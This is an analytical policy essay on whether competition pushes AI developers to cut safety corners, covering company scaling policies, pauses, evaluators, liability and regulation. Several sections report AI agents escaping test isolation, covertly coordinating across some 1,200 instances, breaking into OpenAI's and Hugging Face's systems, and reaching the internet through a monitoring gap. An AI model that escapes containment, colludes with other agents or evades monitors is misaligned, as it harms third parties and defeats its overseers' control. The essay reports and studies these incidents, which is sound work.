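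Users can easily get around the safeguards on an open-weight model because nobody controls access to it, as The Decoder notes in its account of the AI Security Institute's findings. Removing training material therefore has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users who get around the refusals still can't use a skill the model never learned. Someone with enough data and computing power could still train the skill back in.

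Keeping weights private gives a company more control over how customers use its models, but it doesn't prove the company is cautious, because keeping them private is also how it makes money. Companies that do this differ in how cautious they are, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Nationality is a poor guide to caution, since Z.ai and Moonshot are both Chinese and Amazon, an American company, publishes weights too.

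Most of these precautions guard against people misusing a model, so they are weaker evidence of how thoroughly a developer checks whether its agent would seek power on its own.

### Whether the least careful advance fastest

Being less careful should help a developer get ahead of an otherwise equal rival, but the leading companies have the most computing power and skilled staff. They also have the most to lose from a scandal. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the four highest-ranked models on a general index were all closed and the next four were open-weight. Z.ai's model, which refused nothing, was months behind the leading models.

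Moonshot's precautions don't seem to have reduced its model's general ability much either. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The precautions mainly weakened its hacking. An intelligence service or a criminal group would prefer a developer that skipped such precautions, so carelessness may give developers the biggest advantage in the most dangerous abilities.

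The least careful developers can cause trouble even if they trail the leaders, as long as others aren't ready when they catch up. If the leaders held back a dangerous hacking agent while they tested it, they would have about six or seven months before an open-weight model could do the same. In that time, defenders would have to find and fix the flaws, and users would have to install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, could exploit even the delay between fix and installation. For six Firefox releases, it turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

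## What AI companies have done when speed and safety conflicted

Leading AI companies publish policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model. OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025 to account for what rivals do, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Later in 2026, both companies stopped or slowed some of their work, mostly after their agents had accessed computers without permission.

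### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, alongside stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter ones on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation "has not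 yet arisen".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also explains what had gone wrong with the old policy:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
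- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic pointed to competition when it eased its AI safety restrictions. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

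Ambiguous tests would also be a problem for a company with no rivals, but it could wait for the laboratory study to finish. Competition can make a company that waits fall behind, so it probably explains more of the change than Anthropic's list suggests.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. In its favour, the policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that rivals create anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

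Version 3.0 also retains a narrower commitment to delay. It applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies only when a delay would do the least harm to the company's competitive position.

For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic has recently progressed at about twice the historical rate, which is close to that threshold. But even if Anthropic crossed it, the promise would probably not bind the company, because OpenAI is level with Anthropic on many tests. The wording isn't settled either, since Anthropic had issued three further revisions by the end of May.

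Anthropic doesn't give way to every pressure. Its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head three days after the new policy took effect, and it refused to back down even though the refusal was already costing it money. The promise it gave up, by contrast, was about a situation it might face later.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI had made an exception for competition almost a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. The company says it won't deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

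In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

The exception limits how much safety a company must maintain at the expense of its market. It also gives the least careful developer more influence. If every other company promised only to be somewhat safer than the worst one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry, even if they all kept their promises.

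### Testing time and the pace of releases

The same 2025 article reports accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards to release models faster and had been late in publishing safety test results. Twelve former employees also warned, in a court brief supporting Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. The claim that testing has become shorter is plausible but hard to check, because the former employees were supporting one side in a lawsuit and companies don't routinely publish how long they test each model.

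The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google model releases in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or roughly one every two weeks. Each model could have had more than two weeks of testing, because a company can test several at once. At that pace, if every model were tested for a month, about two would be in testing at any time.

A fast release pace alone is weak evidence that a company has neglected safety. It leaves less time to learn from one release before the next, which is the problem Anthropic had with its laboratory studies. But several small steps may be safer than one large step, because each new model differs less from one that people already know.

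### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced to measure the full risk. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

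About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF). At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

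OpenAI had an early warning when an internal service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and it began a security response the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The response did not stop the agents at first, since investigators found them communicating between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

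The agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company never had to weigh the benefits of deploying it against the risks, so a policy that applied only before release could not have prevented the harm. This is close to what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. The important decisions concerned how to run a test, such as how thoroughly to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them.

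Pressure to move fast can affect those decisions too, but there is no direct evidence that it did here. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every test in which models used tools. It may have wanted to save time and computing power, or it may have misjudged where the danger was.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. A commenter on the report objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that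 the US National Transportation Safety Board gets.

METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, which would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

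Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real computers outside the test, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An outside partner had set up the isolation incorrectly. The two affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. The rate was about one case in 47,000 runs, so a company might run thousands of tests without seeing a problem.

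### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let some resume under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

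OpenAI's reasons were the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". The expanded monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

In July, critics had already argued that OpenAI might have passed its own red line. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes the policy in which OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

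OpenAI halted only part of its work. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest safeguards, while many other jobs waited. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether those safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI was judging that itself while it rewrote the policy, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says it had admitted was outdated.

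On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for the release of GPT-6 Astra. By October, Epoch AI was testing the model on its staff's work. The rating briefly delayed the model's release and changed the terms.

The next incident came on 20 September. An agent in a training run was meant to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they seem to have acted about two hours late.

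OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers and experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, so OpenAI may have been concerned about its reputation as well as the gap.

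Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services throughout the pause, so it slowed the development of future products without cutting off revenue from existing ones. It lasted less than two weeks, well short of a general slowdown.

The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a company that made no progress for 25 days would have agents limited to tasks about 15% shorter than otherwise. This is an upper estimate of the pauses' effect, because some of OpenAI's work continued. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was still among the best models available.

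These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument from February, because a leading company stopped some of its work twice and kept its position. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a safety problem took a year to solve. At the same doubling time, a year's delay would limit a company's agents to tasks about a tenth as long as they could otherwise do.

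Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not publicly join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. According to 北京商报, Anthropic later moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its training environments and suspended training it considered non-essential. It did this after incidents of its own, so it isn't clear that OpenAI's example influenced it.

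### Safety cases and staged releases

OpenAI has also changed how it decides whether to continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The paper describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

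Before the September incident, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Writing the assumptions down made it clear what had failed and gave the company a reason to stop, but didn't reveal the gap beforehand.

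Since November, OpenAI has described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released to the public. It says it can stop training or withhold a model if the evidence isn't good enough. Monitoring now stops a run automatically if a model reaches the internet, which should prevent a repeat of September's delay.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described giving some staff access to a model designed to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI withdrew access before any public release and used the failures to design better tests.

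OpenAI and Anthropic now give some models to selected partners first, and OpenAI restricts its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and biology to people it has vetted. A company can still earn money from a model it keeps from most people. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT-6 Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model for vetted users, costs three times as much as its predecessor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

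After details of the Hugging Face attack became public, both companies promised to let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some of the evidence about its safety work was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

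Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions but can remove confidential information from what they publish.

That exception proved to be large. METR published its first assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial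 reason to remove it, and possibly a safety reason too, since helping rivals could intensify the race. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's own models can use Slack once the company approves them for use by its staff.

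OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Evaluators can make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but the company still decides what to do about it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision about deployment. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group. An evaluator who found a serious danger could warn the public, which would put pressure on the company not to release the model, but could not stop the release.

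### How much competition explains

Competition best explains the looser policies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both mention rivals, and a company without rivals would have no reason to make a promise that lapses when it loses its lead. It would also have less reason to release a new model every few weeks, although customers and investors might still want frequent improvements.

Competition is harder to blame for the security failures. OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking ability, so it knew they might be able to attack other computers. A company under less pressure might have isolated them better from the start, since most of the remedies seem to have required time, money and engineering rather than a scientific discovery. But the September gap appeared after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its systems, when it had good reason to avoid another incident, so competent staff may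 have missed it without being rushed.

AI companies have mostly shown restraint after something went wrong. The pauses, the wider monitoring and the embedded evaluators all followed the break-in. But companies sometimes act before an incident, particularly when the precaution leaves the product competitive. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 while it was still unsure whether its models needed them, and it says they came at a reasonable cost. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights.

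By their own accounts, AI companies deploy models whose safety they can't assure. OpenAI says nobody can yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. Once a model leaves OpenAI's isolated research systems, the company relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of the most advanced AI it expects to build.

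A company with no rivals might well accept some of this risk too, but it could wait much longer for better evidence. OpenAI, while competing with other companies, stopped for about two weeks when its own agents broke out of their tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet shown that it would hold back a profitable model for a year because of a danger that had not caused harm.

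## What could hold developers back

Strong incentives to build a technology don't guarantee that anyone will build it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

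Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. If developers understood that an AI would do them enormous harm, they would have no incentive to build it, though they might still build it by mistake.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, makes a similar case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember only the weapons that states built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still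 need proper study.

### Cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power

Grace's list includes human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. Hardly anyone pursues either, although countries never explicitly agreed not to. China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies. Moral disapproval probably explains most of this restraint, but cloning also offers little quick profit. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than 20 years for the results, while an AI company can earn money from a new model within days.

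Grace's colleague Jeffrey Heninger examined geoengineering and nuclear power in a series of case studies called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023). The kind of geoengineering he studied would put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But as of 2023, no country had tried it, and neither of the two outdoor experiments proposed since 2010 had gone ahead.

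Most climate scientists opposed the idea, so governments rarely funded research on it. Environmental groups campaigned against the experiments, and without experiments, large countries did not know enough about the risks to go further. Until 2006, even publishing on the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared each year.

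A few disapproving scientists could not stop AI in this way, because companies already pay for the research themselves and many thousands of people have built careers on it.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it was already a working industry when the restraint began. In the United States, safety rules grew stricter and often changed while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and almost nobody has started one since. Italy closed all its plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to do the same after the accident at Fukushima in 2011. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The reduced waste and lower risk of accidents were worth about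 $0.2 billion a year.

Economics may explain some of the restraint on nuclear power. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. But restraint may be one reason nuclear power stayed expensive, since industries usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. Nuclear construction costs in South Korea are about a quarter of those in the United States. The price of AI has fallen so fast that regulators would have much less time to keep it expensive in a similar way.

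The three technologies compare with AI roughly as follows:

| | Human cloning | Geoengineering | Nuclear power | Powerful AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Mostly feared | Mostly feared | Famous accidents | Some break-ins by agents |
| Gain to whoever goes ahead | Small and slow | Small for companies, larger for big countries | Moderate | Very large and fast |
| Possible suppliers | Many laboratories | Large countries, perhaps a few companies | Few | A handful at the frontier, many more with open-weight models |
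| Detection | Hard at first | Easy | Easy | Easy to find a data centre, hard to tell what it is doing |

The biggest difference is in the second row. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that the main reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that the private gains were unclear. The whole world would share the benefits of geoengineering, for example, but whoever did it would have to pay for it. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to develop and earned nothing along the way. By contrast, AI companies can sell every intermediate model.

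If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, restraint also has to be more widespread than it was with nuclear power. Italy's nuclear ban made Italians safer from accidents at Italian plants, even though neighbouring France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. A country that banned powerful AI agents would gain much less protection if its neighbours built them.

Restraint can also lapse when people want the benefits enough. AI companies need so much electricity that some of the largest are now embracing nuclear power (Jamison, 2026, *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*). AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that people are using the idea of an AI race with China to justify weaker nuclear safety standards.

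### What customers will put up with

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect customers to provide much of the restraint. Organisations where a mistake could kill a patient or lose a lawsuit won't hand over important work until a system has proved reliable, which can take years. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo, a more cautious competitor, kept expanding. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets work less well when the harm falls on people outside the transaction, as it can with social media, and favour regulating such problems industry by industry.

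Some evidence from 2026 suggests that adoption could be slow. Agents still do most freelance projects badly, and the need for human review limits what companies get from coding agents. These problems can slow adoption even among buyers who have never thought about catastrophe.

But revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than superforecasters expected, so customers have not been slow to pay for AI. People can also adopt AI quickly where errors do little harm and are easy to catch, as in much of programming.

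Some uses don't depend on cautious customers, which is a more serious problem for the theory. AI companies use their own agents for research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Demand for reliability will probably slow the spread of agents through hospitals and banks, but it restrains AI laboratories, intelligence services and criminal groups much less.

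### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes dangerous deployments less profitable by requiring developers to compensate the people their systems injure. EU countries will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

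David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also prefers product liability to government approval of models. Liability has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which precautions are adequate. The developer, which usually knows most about its system, has a reason to work that out.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, society would want the developer to stop if the risk were above 0.3%. Suppose the developer had $10 billion to gain and Anthropic's $131 billion in cash. Even if a court could take all of that cash, the developer would stop only if the risk were above 7.6%, because it could not lose more than it had. If the disaster would cost $100 billion instead, the company could pay in full, and liability would stop it at a risk of 10%.

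On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in one of two lawsuits filed that month that go beyond ordinary claims for compensation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to secure their internal tests as well as their products.

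Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about AI's danger to humanity.

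An order against all five companies would reduce their fear of one another, since each would know the other four had to stop too. But it would not bind other developers, including those in China. The nonprofits also face a difficult case, because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and the catastrophe the nonprofits most want to prevent hasn't happened.

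### The laws already in force

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

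These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. A developer can comply with SB 53 while accepting a high risk, as long as its published framework allows that. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every six and a half minutes at October's rate of revenue. The law probably affects private gain more through publicity and lawsuits than through fines. It also makes companies' promises public and enforceable, which gives each company slightly more reason to believe its rivals will keep theirs.

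The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2.4 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Every company that wants to sell in Europe faces the same rules, so neglecting safety gives a company less of an advantage over its competitors. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it does less to restrict a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

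The American laws and the European one do little to reduce the number of developers building powerful AI agents. Chip controls do more, but only by making it harder for some developers to train and run large models.

### Asking for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would address the fear of rivals, because a company or country could slow down without giving up its position to another.

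A letter is not binding, but AI companies compete hard for these employees. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. Amodei is describing his own company, but his account suggests a way for staff to give companies a commercial reason to be cautious.

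In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines a possible federal law. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and for a slower pace of development in September. The new plan would require developers to:

- assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally
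- submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations
- let evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee
- wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

The government could also block the training, internal use or public release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

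The waiting period and the power to block a model mainly address developers' fear of falling behind rivals. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. If the law makes them all wait, their order need not change. Unlike most existing law, the plan also covers models before their release, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

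Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the waiting period. If the period started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model whose forecasts have changed a lot in a few months. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

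Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two men disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. A two-month delay would be valuable if researchers were nearly ready, but would make little difference if they needed ten more years.

### The objection that big companies would benefit

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses are building.

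The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everyone. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its revenue at October's rate, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies and models. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the start-up, and $50 million would be a serious obstacle for few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

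Exempting small developers has a drawback too. Safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and modify to remove the safeguards. Fixed costs would reduce the number of developers, which might make a catastrophe less likely, but they would also protect the largest companies from competition, so legislators can't fully avoid both problems.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company does have an interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it isn't evidence that a waiting period would fail.

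Sacks has also told the companies that if they don't want superintelligence, they can agree not to build it. He objects to suspending antitrust law for this purpose, saying it would let them "form a cartel". Each company is free to slow down alone, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A company that followed his advice by making a binding agreement with its rivals might therefore face a lawsuit. A law that applied to all of them would avoid that problem.

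### What Washington and Beijing are willing to do

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the federal government had set no new limits by early December.

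The administration's statements on AI have been mixed. In September, Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Congress may be willing to pass different laws after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but Trump could still veto them.

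The companies are now asking for more than the government offers. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

China's government seems more willing to regulate AI than before. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in any Chinese outlet of such authority.

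Neither announcement commits China to slowing down. A government can set strict standards for the products its citizens use and still want its developers to catch up with the Americans as quickly as possible.

### Losing ground to China

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The risk of an American slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best public American ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure, so a two-month delay would use up a fifth to two-thirds of the gap.

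The real loss would probably be smaller than this subtraction suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and published research, and so would slow down somewhat too. But they would slow down by less than the full two months, and a pause of several years would almost certainly give them time to overtake American developers.

Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the comparison with an arms race is misleading, because one country can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to advanced AI may be the AI itself. This argument matters only if the risk of losing control is high. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of losing control of an American AI may reasonably worry more about China, but someone who puts the chance at 50% should not.

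### Checking that others have stopped

An agreement with China would remove much of this problem if each side could verify that the other was keeping it. This would be harder than verifying a nuclear agreement. Anyone building a reactor soon reveals what they are doing, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Satellites can find a large data centre, and inspectors could count its chips. A waiting period would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know whether engineers had used a new model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside American companies might see this, but neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its leading laboratories. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could at least measure.

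The United States and China have started on a less demanding measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set it up. The hotline requires no inspections, but it doesn't show either country whether the other is holding back.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly, for the same reason that companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep racing when news reaches them slowly. If the American lead is only three months, inspectors who took six months to discover a violation would be too late to protect that lead.
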